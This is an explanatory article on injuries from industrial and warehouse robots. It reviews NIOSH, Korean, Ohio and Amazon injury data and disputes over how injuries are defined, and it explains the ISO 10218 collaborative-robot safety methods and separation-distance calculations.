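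Maintenance appears in 42 percent of the robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2004 and in 73 percent of those from 2005 to 2017. The increase may reflect fuller descriptions rather than a growing danger, because the census greatly expanded the space for them in 2011. Layne treats both percentages as lower bounds, and the later one is probably closer to the true share. A standard code for being caught in machinery during maintenance or cleaning covered only 11 of the deaths, fewer than half the number of maintenance cases he found by reading the descriptions.

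Even the death count depends on how researchers identify cases. EHS Today reported that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne thinks his keywords missed some cases. They did not include "manipulator" or "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot), for example.

### What injured workers were doing in Korea

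*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines a larger series of 369 South Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. Of these, 46 percent happened during operation, 43 percent during maintenance and 11 percent during installation or preparation.

"Operation" sounds like ordinary production, but Lee and colleagues write that these accidents involved abnormal jobs. They give three typical examples:

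- removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot
- checking whether the products were in good order
- dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved

Removing a foreign object is the kind of exception handling that fell to recycling sorters and airport cleaners. The study does not give separate numbers for the three examples, so it does not show how many operators were clearing something and how many were only inspecting the product. It does suggest that an injury recorded as "during operation" may have involved a jam.

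Part of the body was caught or crushed in 52 percent of the accidents, and another 36 percent were collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often (31 percent), followed by the head and face (24 percent).

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to "access to dangerous places or parts". But a worker who has to clear an object from inside a robot's reach has to enter a dangerous place. The researchers plausibly blame heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines for much of this behaviour, but the article does not show how they established this for individual accidents. They also criticise three companies' risk assessments of robot tasks, which listed 70 hazards in all, for leaving out job stress and the way the work was organised.

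In 1984, a robot fatally pinned a worker against a safety pole, in the first robot death that NIOSH investigated. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* concluded that the victim's behaviour may have been the major contributing factor. He had 15 years' experience and had been trained not to enter the area, but the safety rail had openings and colleagues had seen him go in before. Attributing the death to his behaviour does not explain why an experienced operator kept going in.

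In a 2017 version of its robotics page, OSHA wrote that "many" robot accidents, not most as The Week reported, happen in non-routine conditions such as programming, maintenance, testing, setup and adjustment. According to Layne, OSHA's technical manual bases a similar statement on studies from Japan and Sweden. The Korean figures are consistent with this, but a task's share of accidents is a poor measure of its risk without the hours spent on it.

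If maintenance took up 5 percent of the hours Korean workers spent near robots, it would be about 14 times as dangerous per hour as their other work near robots. If it took up 20 percent, it would be about three times as dangerous. Nobody has published the hours, so the accident shares don't show how dangerous maintenance is relative to other work.

### Severe injuries

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

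Sanders and colleagues also analysed the employers' descriptions for patterns in the workers' tasks, the events that led to the injuries and the contributing factors. They recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. People who clear faults often reach into a machine while the rest of the body stays outside, so a sensor that detects a person standing in the way may miss a hand.

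Michigan is missing from the database that Sanders and colleagues searched because it is one of the states with their own safety agencies, so an amputation at one of the Michigan plants described above would not appear there. In Layne's study, Michigan and Ohio had the most robot deaths of any state, with six each.

### A thousand claims in Ohio

The largest American dataset comes from Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword search on the records of the state's compensation insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. The search found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each description and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related.

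Most of the claims were comparatively minor. About 85 percent were medical-only, meaning the insurer pays for treatment and the worker is off for no more than seven days. Some of these would still count as days-away cases in the national statistics. The remaining 159 claims accounted for 91 percent of the $8.3 million total cost, and claims from the six workers with permanent total disability accounted for about half of it.

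An object or piece of equipment struck the worker in 28 percent of the claims, and the worker struck against something in 15 percent. Overexertion, including strains from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, accounted for 21 percent. Falls, slips and trips were 11 percent of the claims but nearly 30 percent of the cost. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

The study sorts claims by the worker's occupation, which was known for 842 of them, but not by task. Welders and related trades had the most claims, with 123, followed by labourers and material movers with 108. Industrial machinery mechanics, who repair machines, had 56, or 7 percent of the 842. Supervisors had 49 and cleaners 22. Most of the injured workers were therefore probably near the robot for some reason other than a repair job. Some may have been clearing a jam and others were probably loading parts,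 but the study's figures don't separate the two.

Of the 158 claims in the service sector, 114 (72 percent) came from temporary-help firms, and 98 of those 114 workers were working in manufacturing settings. Most of the "service" claims were therefore factory injuries recorded under the industry of the agency that hired out the worker. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often have too little safety training and don't know the workplace well. Both problems would matter when a robot stops and someone nearby has to decide whether it is safe to reach in. But without the number of temporary workers or their hours near robots, the study can't show that they were injured more often than permanent staff.

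Suresh and colleagues also write that claims from the service sector rose over the period and deserve closer attention. The increase, from six claims in 2001 to eight in 2020, was not statistically significant.

### Why 75.7 percent "collaborative" does not mean cobots

According to the study's abstract, 75.7 percent of the claims involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications". Because of how the researchers coded the claims, this figure does not show that modern cobots have caused three-quarters of Ohio's robot injuries since 2001.

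Two reviewers independently read each description, usually one to three sentences long, and put the claim into one of three categories: collaborative, autonomous or automatic, and undetermined. A third reviewed their disagreements. "Collaborative" meant an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, with a reference to the ISO 10218 robot safety standard. Layne recounts that traditional industrial robots had been welding and handling materials in car plants for decades before cobots appeared, so a worker hurt while feeding parts to an old welding robot could be classed as a collaborative case.

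The dates of the claims are also a problem, because the number of claims fell over the period and the early years contributed more than their share. Manufacturing, for instance, had 68 claims in 2001 and 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues date the safety standards for collaborative arms to 2012 and 2016, so many of the claims predate them.

The reviewers also coded whether the robot was in a cage and whether it had power:

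| Question about the robot | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the application collaborative? | 815 | 34 | 227 |
| Was the robot in a cage? | 150 | 336 | 590 |
| Was the power on? | 522 | 202 | 352 |

Even if all 336 uncaged robots were among the 815 cases that the study classifies as collaborative, the other 479 (59 percent) would involve a robot that was caged or whose cage status was unknown.

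The number may only mean that most of the injured people were working with the robot, and that few were hurt by a machine running entirely on its own. It doesn't show whether cobots are safer than caged arms. Answering that would require studies of the machines themselves.

### Did robot injuries really halve?

Claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent between 2001 and 2020, and the more serious lost-time claims fell by 61 percent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better technology played a part. That may be right, because robot installations worldwide rose steeply over much of the period, which suggests that injuries per robot fell.

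But the study has no count of the robots in Ohio or of the people working near them. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates because they did not have reliable employee numbers for every employer. There could also be fewer claims because fewer people work near robots, or because workers who fear retaliation don't file.

The insurer's records also exclude many of the largest employers, which tend to insure themselves. Robots have been most common in big factories, and at least 71 percent of the deaths in Layne's study were at employers with more than 100 workers. Only one of the Ohio claims included death benefits, while Layne found six robot deaths in the state, though over a different period, 1992 to 2017. Some of those deaths may have happened at plants the insurer did not cover.

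### What the records leave out

All three American studies relied on keyword searches because the official codes could not reliably identify robots. Such searches can return irrelevant cases as well as miss relevant ones. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker pinned against a hot mould by a robotic arm, but also a worker who lost a finger while removing a tyre from a rim. Nothing in the title of the second entry connects the accident to a robot.

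The codes have improved since the years these studies cover. For injuries from 2023 onwards, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a revised classification that includes "Autonomous or robotic system failure". It also separates injuries during normal machine operation from those during maintenance or malfunction. It adds the worker's activity and location, which previously only the census of deaths recorded. In December 2025, the National Demolition Association reported in *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* that OSHA had applied the classification to the descriptions in employers' injury records for the first time.

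However, the new robot code covers only failures. The forklift in Washington worked as its manufacturer intended when it lowered its forks, so a coder might reasonably omit the code. The changes also make new data hard to compare with old, and because software assigns many of the codes, a vague description can result in the wrong code. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number, which would at least show what kind of machine it was.

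The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* has fields for the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, its source, the worker's activity and the location, but none for who was responsible for watching the robot. Statisticians working from these fields therefore cannot find details that an investigator can, such as that an alarm was sounding or that only one person knew a code.

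Researchers could still use the activity field to make a rough estimate. If a record lists a worker's occupation as material mover and the activity as repairing or unjamming a machine, that worker was probably handling an exception outside their formal job. Researchers could count such cases in the data from 2023 onwards and compare them with injuries to mechanics doing the same work. To tell which group was at greater risk, they would also need to know how many hours each group spent on that work.

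## Do robots raise or lower a workplace's injury rate?

Researchers who search injury records for robots find only accidents in which someone mentioned one. They would miss a picker who strains a shoulder lifting products off robot-carried shelves all day, because no robot touched the picker. To learn whether robots make a workplace safer overall, researchers have to compare injury rates from all causes.

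Economists found that injuries fell in American factories as robots spread, while journalists and a coalition of labour unions found more injuries at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. These results seem to contradict each other, but they come from different industries and different machines. The studies of Amazon also disagree with one another, partly because they define "serious" injuries differently.

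### Factories in areas with more robots

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, linked injury rates to the spread of industrial robots between 2005 and 2011. The rates came from an OSHA survey of about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in hazardous industries. The survey did not record which workplaces had robots, and the International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, with no regional breakdown. The researchers therefore estimated how many robots each local labour market was likely to have:

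exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1990 × its robots nationwide per 1,000 workers employed in 1990)

Suppose carmaking provided 5 percent of an area's jobs in 1990, and the industry now has 40 robots for every 1,000 workers it had then. Carmaking adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 robots per 1,000 workers to that area's exposure.

Another factor could increase both robot adoption and injuries. In a boom, for example, a factory might buy robots and also hire inexperienced workers, who have more accidents. To address this, Gihleb and colleagues predicted each area's exposure to robots from its job mix in 1970 and robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries. A boom in Ohio has little influence on how many robots Swedish carmakers buy. They also compared each area with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country.

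For every additional 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation of exposure, recordable cases fell by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, compared with an average of 7.1. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75 cases, or 28 percent. Robot exposure grew by much less than one standard deviation over those years, and the researchers estimate that this growth reduced cases by about 0.33 per 100 workers.

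Gihleb and colleagues found no sign that injury rates were already falling faster between 1996 and 2001 in the areas that gained robots after 2005. This makes it more credible that robots reduced injuries, rather than that these areas were getting safer anyway.

The study found no significant effect outside manufacturing. In transportation, the sector that usually includes warehouses, the estimate was an increase of 0.2 cases with a standard error of 1.2, which is compatible with either a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. The study also ends in 2011, a year before Amazon bought Kiva, whose robots carry Amazon's shelves, and the federation's count of industrial robots excludes such robots. The study is therefore good evidence about factories but almost none about goods-to-person robots.

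The type of injury matters for the comparison with Amazon. The combined rate of days-away and restricted-duty cases fell by 0.84 per 100 workers, but days-away cases did not change significantly, so nearly all of the improvement was in injuries that did not keep people off work. Gihleb and colleagues suggest that robots moved people into less physical jobs, and the share of workers in highly physical occupations fell by about 6 percent. In German survey data that followed the same people over time, greater exposure to robots was associated with a 4 percent fall in physically intensive work and a 5 percent fall in disability.

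Some harm from robots also does not show up in injury rates. In the United States, deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of an area's exposure to robots, which the researchers attribute to pressure and fear in the job market. They found no comparable decline in mental health in Germany, where fewer people had lost their jobs to robots.

### Amazon's warehouses with and without robots

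The best evidence on warehouses comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), which used annual injury records for 2016 to 2020 from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, where workers pick and pack orders. It counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work, and as non-severe if it led only to restricted duty or medical treatment. Warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones.

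Robots could plausibly raise or lower injury rates. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, attributes the fall to robots taking over heavy lifting and long walks. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting", but said their targets were sometimes two to three times higher than at traditional sites. The work was also more repetitive, which burned some people out and led others to "zone out".

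If pace causes the extra injuries, the difference between robotic and traditional warehouses should be largest when they are busiest. Burtch and colleagues tested this by combining three comparisons, which set robotic warehouses against traditional ones, peak periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday against the rest of the year, and sprains and strains against injuries such as cuts and fractures. They found a relative rise in sprains and strains at robotic sites during peak periods. A warehouse that recorded more injuries of every kind all year round would not produce this result.

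This supports the pace explanation, but peak periods also bring overtime and new staff, which may have affected robotic sites more. Amazon chose which buildings got robots, so other differences between the buildings could account for part of the 40 and 77 percent figures. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries only partly to pace.

### What counts as serious

Journalists had already reported higher injury rates at robotic sites. Reveal, the news outlet of the Center for Investigative Reporting, found 9.6 serious injuries per 100 workers at 23 Amazon sites in 2018, compared with an industry average of 4. Its 2020 investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found a rate of 7.7 at Amazon's fulfilment centres in 2019, and higher rates at robotic than at non-robotic sites in every year from 2016. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse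 jobs more dangerous* (2020) puts that gap at more than 50 percent.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions that campaigns to organise workers at companies such as Amazon, calculated a similar figure from the records employers send to OSHA. Its *Primed for Pain* (2021) gives the 2019 rate of serious injuries as 7.9 per 100 workers at robotic sites and 5.1 at the others. The comparison covers only "sortable" warehouses, which handle small and medium-sized goods, so it at least doesn't mix them with furniture warehouses.

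Both Reveal and the coalition count an injury as serious if the worker missed days or went onto restricted duty. In 2020, Amazon told The Daily Dot that Reveal had misnamed an ordinary OSHA measure, the rate of cases with days away, restriction or transfer, and that the measure could include a small strain. Amazon was right about the definition, but in the coalition's totals for 2024, the average case involved about 52 days away or on restricted duty, so most of the injuries were probably not trivial.

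An invented example shows how the two findings can both hold. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 2 days-away cases and 4 restricted-duty cases per 100 workers a year, and a warehouse with robots differs by the percentages Burtch and colleagues found:

| Cases per 100 workers | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Days-away | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Restricted-duty | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| "Severe" in Burtch and colleagues' sense | 2.0 | 1.2 |
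| "Serious" in the coalition's sense | 6.0 | 8.3 |

Using data from the same two buildings, one researcher could report a 40 percent fall in severe injuries and another a 38 percent rise in serious injuries.

The example depends on most of the cases being restricted-duty to begin with, but at Amazon in 2019 most were not. Across its warehouses, the coalition counted 5.1 days-away cases and 2.7 restricted-duty cases per 100 workers. Applying the same percentages to those rates gives 3.1 and 4.8, so the total stays at 7.8. For the percentages to produce the increase in serious cases from 5.1 to 7.9 that the coalition found, about four-fifths of the serious cases at the non-robotic sites would have had to be restricted-duty. Company-wide, about a third were.

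The definitions explain why one study shows a fall and another a rise, but not why the coalition's gap is so large. The coalition's comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the buildings, and the two analyses cover different years.

Later figures are also mixed. The Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* (2022) compares 55 robotic sites with 14 others for 2021. Robotic sites had 4.9 restricted-duty cases per 100 workers, against 3.5 elsewhere, which fits Burtch and colleagues' finding. The rates of days-away cases don't fit it, because they were almost equal, at 1.6 and 1.5. The Center described 7.3 and 5.7 as the serious-injury rates, but those are the total rates in its own chart. The serious rates, which combine restricted-duty and days-away cases, come to about 6.5 and 5.0, so the rate at robotic sites was still roughly 30 percent higher.

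Amazon reports the opposite for 2022, with lower recordable and lost-time injury rates at its robotic sites than at its other sites. Amazon and the coalition may be using different comparison groups. In the coalition's data, injuries were more frequent at delivery stations, the smaller buildings where workers load vans. If Amazon counted these stations among its non-robotic sites, its robotic warehouses would look safer even with no difference in injury rates between them and similar warehouses without robots.

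### Light duty

A change in Amazon's policy makes the split between the two kinds of injury even harder to interpret. In 2018 the company began creating temporary posts for injured workers who could not do their normal jobs. The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) reports that days-away cases fell from 80 percent of the company's serious injuries in 2018 to 26 percent in 2022. A worker whose strained back would have kept them at home in 2018 would probably have been given a temporary post in 2022.

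If robotic warehouses adopted the programme earlier or used it more, that would produce part of the pattern Burtch and colleagues found, even if robots had no effect on workers' backs. An email that Reveal obtained is a hint that this happened. The safety director for the robotic warehouses wrote in it that extending the policy to all fulfilment centres could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70 percent, so the policy was evidently not yet in use everywhere.

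Relabelling cannot raise the total number of injuries, though, which limits how much it can explain. In the invented example, moving 0.8 cases from days-away to restricted duty would lift restricted-duty cases from 4 to 4.8, but it would not explain the other 2.3 extra cases. With Amazon's actual mix in 2019, including cases that needed only treatment, the same percentages imply about 2 fewer days-away cases and 3 more cases of other kinds. Relabelling could then account for as much as two-thirds of the increase, leaving about one extra injury per 100 workers.

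### Does the pace of work cause the extra injuries?

Amazon expected workers to pick about 100 items an hour at a traditional warehouse and as many as 400 at a robotic one, according to Carrier Management's (2020) summary of an investigation by Reveal. The robots remove the walking between items and the short rest that comes with it. Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at OSHA, told Reveal that injuries will increase if workers have to lift products faster to keep up.

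Software enforces the pace. A timer starts when a worker picks an item, and if the next pick takes too long, the system logs the gap as "time off task". Managers can discipline or dismiss people based on these figures, according to the union coalition. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an academic study of Amazon's fulfilment centres, also notes that productivity metrics set the pace and that data from workers' handheld devices show whether they meet it.

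Amazon suspended part of this system from March to October 2020, early in the pandemic, when it stopped issuing warnings for low productivity. The injury rate in its warehouses fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020, and the total rate at robotic sites was only 14 percent higher than at the others. In 2021, after Amazon restored productivity discipline, the total rate was 28 percent higher at robotic sites.

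That is what one would expect if pace were the cause, but the pandemic changed nearly everything else about the work too. The breakdown of injuries also fits the pace explanation poorly. Days-away cases halved in 2020, from 5.1 to 2.6, while restricted-duty cases rose from 2.7 to 3.3. If speed mostly causes sprains that lead to restricted duty, restricted-duty cases should have fallen as well. The light-duty programme may have hidden such a fall by moving cases into restricted duty at the same time.

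Amazon had its own staff study why injuries fell in 2020, and they recommended easing production pressure. Senior managers rejected most of the recommendations because they did not want to slow production. These findings come from an 18-month investigation by the US Senate HELP Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, which published its report in December 2024. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) summarises the findings. The committee also found that Amazon workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as others in warehousing between 2017 and 2023. In material appended to the report, the committee uses "serious" as the unions do, for injuries that led to lost time or modified duty.

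Amazon dismissed the Senate report as selective and out of date. It has long disputed the link to pace, and its safety chief at the time, Heather MacDougall, said that "safety and performance targets can go hand in hand". Inspectors in Washington State disagreed and named the "very high pace of work" as a cause of injuries in citations that Amazon appealed. (State quota laws and a later settlement with OSHA also deal with the pace or strain of the work.)

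The internal studies are the most informative part of the Senate's evidence because Amazon's analysts could see both how fast people worked and how often they were injured. But a recommendation to slow down does not show how many injuries the speed caused, or how much of the speed came from robots, since traditional warehouses also have quotas.

Amazon recorded 770 serious injuries in the week before Prime Day in 2024 and 1,032 in the week of the event. This is weaker evidence of a higher injury rate than it looks, because the company schedules mandatory overtime for such weeks and some of the increase reflects more hours worked. The coalition doesn't give the weekly hours needed to calculate a rate. Burtch and colleagues' comparison of injury types is more informative because longer hours alone should raise cuts and bruises along with strains.

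### The latest figures from Amazon

According to the union coalition's newest detailed analysis, Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, while warehouses run by other companies had 3.0. The analysis does not separate robotic sites from the rest, so it cannot show how much robots contribute to the difference. Amazon also differs from its competitors in many other ways, including the size of its buildings and how it manages the pace of work.

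Amazon has since reported that its recordable injury rate in American general warehousing fell 16 percent in 2025 and 39 percent over six years. Its lost-time rate fell 79 percent over those six years but was flat in 2025. The company credits better ergonomics, staff suggestions and robots such as Robin and Cardinal, which lift and sort packages. It also says strains and similar disorders account for more than half of its recordable injuries.

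Amazon does not publish the restricted-duty rate alongside these two rates, but the percentages allow a rough estimate of the cases that did not involve days away. Applying them to the coalition's 2019 figures gives a total of about 5.5 cases per 100 workers in 2025, of which about 1.1 were days-away cases. That leaves 4.4 others, compared with 3.9 in 2019. All of the six-year improvement may therefore have come from days-away cases, which the light-duty programme was designed to reduce.

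Lost-time cases were flat during 2025, however, so the 16 percent fall must have come from restricted-duty and treatment-only cases, which Burtch and colleagues found to be more common with robots. If the fall is real, these machines may not inevitably cause extra strains.

In 2021, Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. The coalition puts the combined rate for warehouses and delivery stations at 6.6 in 2020 and 6.0 in 2024. Amazon reports reductions of 16 percent in warehousing and 19 percent in courier work for 2025. Those would bring the 2024 figure down to about 5, well above the 3.3 that would be half the 2020 rate.

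### Missing injuries and disputed comparisons

These rates all depend on what Amazon's managers recorded. Type Investigations (2019) reports that OSHA inspectors found 26 injuries missing from the logs of a warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, in 2015, and that employees told the inspectors that supervisors discouraged reporting. In 2022, OSHA cited a site near Albany, New York, for failing to record 11 cases in six weeks.

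The number of cases missing each year at Robbinsville is uncertain. Type Investigations gives the period as four months, which would mean about 78 a year, while the coalition gives ten weeks and arrives at 135. The warehouse recorded 214 cases in 2017, so either figure would be a large omission if it were typical. It may not be, because inspectors choose sites where they suspect trouble.

The Senate committee also found that Amazon kept an internal injury rate that included unreported cases and differed starkly from the public one. It criticised the company for not referring injured workers to outside doctors, which can keep an injury off the official log. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a review of the case for using robots in hazardous work, notes that by some estimates up to 70 percent of occupational injuries are missing from administrative databases.

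In a survey reported by Day (2023), 41 percent of Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job there, as did 51 percent of those with more than three years' service. These figures cover a worker's whole time at the company, so they are not comparable with the official annual rate of 6 per 100.

Poor records would distort the comparison between robotic and traditional sites only if the two kinds of site kept them differently. That risk is greater for minor injuries than for a broken leg, because a manager or on-site medic has more discretion in recording them. The 77 percent increase is therefore less certain than a similar increase in fractures would be. Amazon told The Nation (2024) that the reporting categories are "subjective".

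Industry codes affect how Amazon's injury rate compares with those of other companies. In its 2021 records, Amazon moved 393 buildings from the general warehousing code to the code for couriers and express delivery. The coalition found no change in the work done there. The move takes those buildings out of Amazon's warehouse rate, so anyone using the codes will compare them with delivery companies. Amazon countered, also to The Nation, that competitors report their injuries under different codes, which would make the industry average unreliable.

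Amazon compares its injury rate with the average for warehouses of more than 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 in the figures it used for 2024. Amazon employs 79 percent of the people who work in warehouses that large, so although the comparison matches buildings by size, Amazon is largely comparing itself with itself. The average for all warehouses was lower, at 4.8, but Amazon raises that average too because it has 39 percent of the industry's workers. A rate of 6.2 at Amazon and 3.7 elsewhere gives an average of about 4.7.

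None of this directly shows how robots affect injury rates, because both the codes and the benchmarks separate Amazon from other firms. A claim that Amazon is close to the industry average, or that it is twice as dangerous, should therefore not count as evidence about whether its robots are safe.

### The part that exception handling plays

Robots can affect an injury rate in at least three ways. They can remove hazards, such as lifting heavy loads and walking for miles on concrete. They can make the remaining work faster and narrower, so that workers repeat the same shoulder movement all shift. They also produce exceptions that somebody has to handle. Studies of factories and warehouses give some evidence on removed hazards and pace, but no dataset of injury rates isolates the effect of exception handling.

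Employers report hours to OSHA by building, not by task. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* notes that few data on occupational injuries distinguish between work activities.

Dedicated exception handlers probably cannot explain much of the difference in injury rates between robotic and traditional sites. The robotic warehouse in the invented example had 3.1 more restricted-duty cases per 100 workers. If 5 of every 100 workers handled exceptions and all of the extra injuries were theirs, they would have 62 additional cases a year per 100 handlers. That is about ten times the rate for Amazon as a whole, which someone would probably have noticed.

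The calculation does not cover workers who deal with exceptions informally. A picker who stretches for a product that has slipped to the back of a shelf, or pulls at a jammed container, is handling an exception for a few seconds. Thousands of people do this every shift. If one of them strains their back, it will look like an ordinary picking injury.

Pace and exception handling may also make each other worse. If the timer keeps running while a picker frees a container or warns somebody about a spill, the picker has a reason to rush the task or skip it. Injury rates for whole buildings cannot show how often that leads to an injury.

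Amazon could probably find out more than outside researchers can, because it may be able to use signals from the floor monitors' vests to calculate how many hours people spend on the robots' floor. Dividing the number of injuries there by those hours would give the injury rate for at least the formal part of the job.

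## How much safety do collaborative robots leave to workers?

The danger of handling an exception depends partly on what the robot does when a person comes close. In a collaborative application, sensors, brakes and force limits replace the fence. These measures are good at preventing a moving arm from hitting somebody hard, but they protect less against knives, hot tools and machines that restart after a jam. Much of the protection against those hazards still depends on the people nearby.

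### Four ways to share a space

Engineers have four main methods and often combine them.

With a *monitored stop*, the robot stands still whenever a person is in the shared space. Its motors can stay powered while the control system checks that the arm isn't moving. A worker can load a part and step back, and the robot then resumes work without a full restart.

In *hand guiding*, a worker leads the robot's arm by hand, for example to position a heavy car door. The worker usually has to keep holding down a switch, and letting go stops the arm.

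*Speed-and-separation monitoring* lets the robot keep working while people move around it. Scanners or cameras measure how far away people are, and the robot slows as somebody approaches and stops before they can reach it.

*Power-and-force limiting* allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. The limits come from a table of pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body. They are stricter when a body part cannot move away, such as a hand trapped between the robot arm and a bench, than when the robot arm bumps into a shoulder that can recoil. In more than half of the Korean accidents described earlier, a body part was caught or crushed.

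### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build a robot into a working installation. The 2011 edition listed the four methods with little detail on how to carry them out. In 2016 a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added a distance formula and limits on force and pressure. The 2025 edition absorbs that specification, according to a chapter-by-chapter comparison of the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

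The distance formula is now binding. The table of force and pressure limits is still guidance, although the main text refers to it. Integrators who rely on power-and-force limiting must now measure the contacts their robot can make with people. They choose the measuring points from experience, so a spot nobody thought of can go untested.

The new edition renames the monitored stop "monitored standstill" and makes it a general safety function. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists only the other three methods as collaborative techniques. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot".

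The Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2025) published the American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in September 2025, adopting both ISO parts. A third part covers companies that use robots, and Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (2026) reported its release in January 2026. Part 3 is the most relevant to workers because it covers daily operation. The standard costs at least $655, so few machine operators are likely to have read it.

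In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) points out that a finished robot cell needs no fence if something else protects people from the risks. She chaired the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She says Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. She expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027 and ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own later, so the merger may not be permanent.

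Two of the changes apply directly to exception handling. Integrators must now consider 22 kinds of task in their risk assessment, up from 10, covering the whole life of the installation. Part 1 also covers "reasonably foreseeable" misuse. If a sensor trips on loose plastic several times a day, somebody will eventually reach in without pressing the emergency stop. A designer who follows the new text should plan for that, not just forbid it in the manual.

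### How far away is far enough?

For speed-and-separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is the sum of everything that can close the gap between the moment a person comes within range and the moment the robot is still:

distance = worker's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + intrusion allowance + position uncertainties

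The reaction time is how long the system takes to detect the person and send the stop command. The robot keeps moving at full speed during that time, and the stopping time is how long it then takes to come to rest. The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The uncertainties cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

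Suppose a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The intrusion allowance and the uncertainties add up to 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
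| Braking distance | assumed | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance and uncertainties | assumed | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the worker is about 1.2 metres away. The worker covers more than half of that distance, so a robot that stops quickly needs much less room than one that only moves slowly.

The calculated distance is only as accurate as the values an engineer enters. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, use the formula to set a stop zone that grows with the robot's speed. They assume a person moving at 2 metres per second and a robot that stops in 0.01 seconds. With their values, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs a stop zone of about 0.59 metres. If it took 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, as in the example above, it would need 1.31 metres.

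An arm would have to brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity to stop from that speed in a hundredth of a second. That stopping time may be realistic for slower movements, but an integrator who used it for a fast arm would make the zone less than half the necessary size.

### When a sensor misses a hand or the load changes

In the worked example, the worker and the robot get 0.26 metres closer for every additional tenth of a second the system takes to react. If the scanner misses the worker for half a second, they get 1.3 metres closer. That is more than the whole safety distance, so the worker reaches the robot before it begins to brake.

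A heavier load has a similar effect because the arm takes longer to stop. If the stopping time rises to 0.5 seconds and the braking distance to 0.25 metres, the required distance is 1.61 metres. If someone swaps in a heavier part without updating the settings, the zone will be about 40 centimetres too small, with no visible change in the robot.

With power-and-force limiting, the mass and shape of the load also affect how badly a collision can hurt someone. The energy of an impact doubles if the moving mass doubles, and quadruples if the speed doubles. A force of 100 newtons gives a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 200 on a metal edge of half a square centimetre, so an arm can stay within its force limit and still cut someone.

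Standards also grade the reliability of the control system. Hartmann and colleagues report that most industrial robots must meet "performance level d", while a new class of very light, slow and weak robots can meet a lower level. Level d allows, on average, less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That figure covers faults such as a broken circuit, but not cases where a camera works as designed and still fails to recognise a hand in a wet glove.

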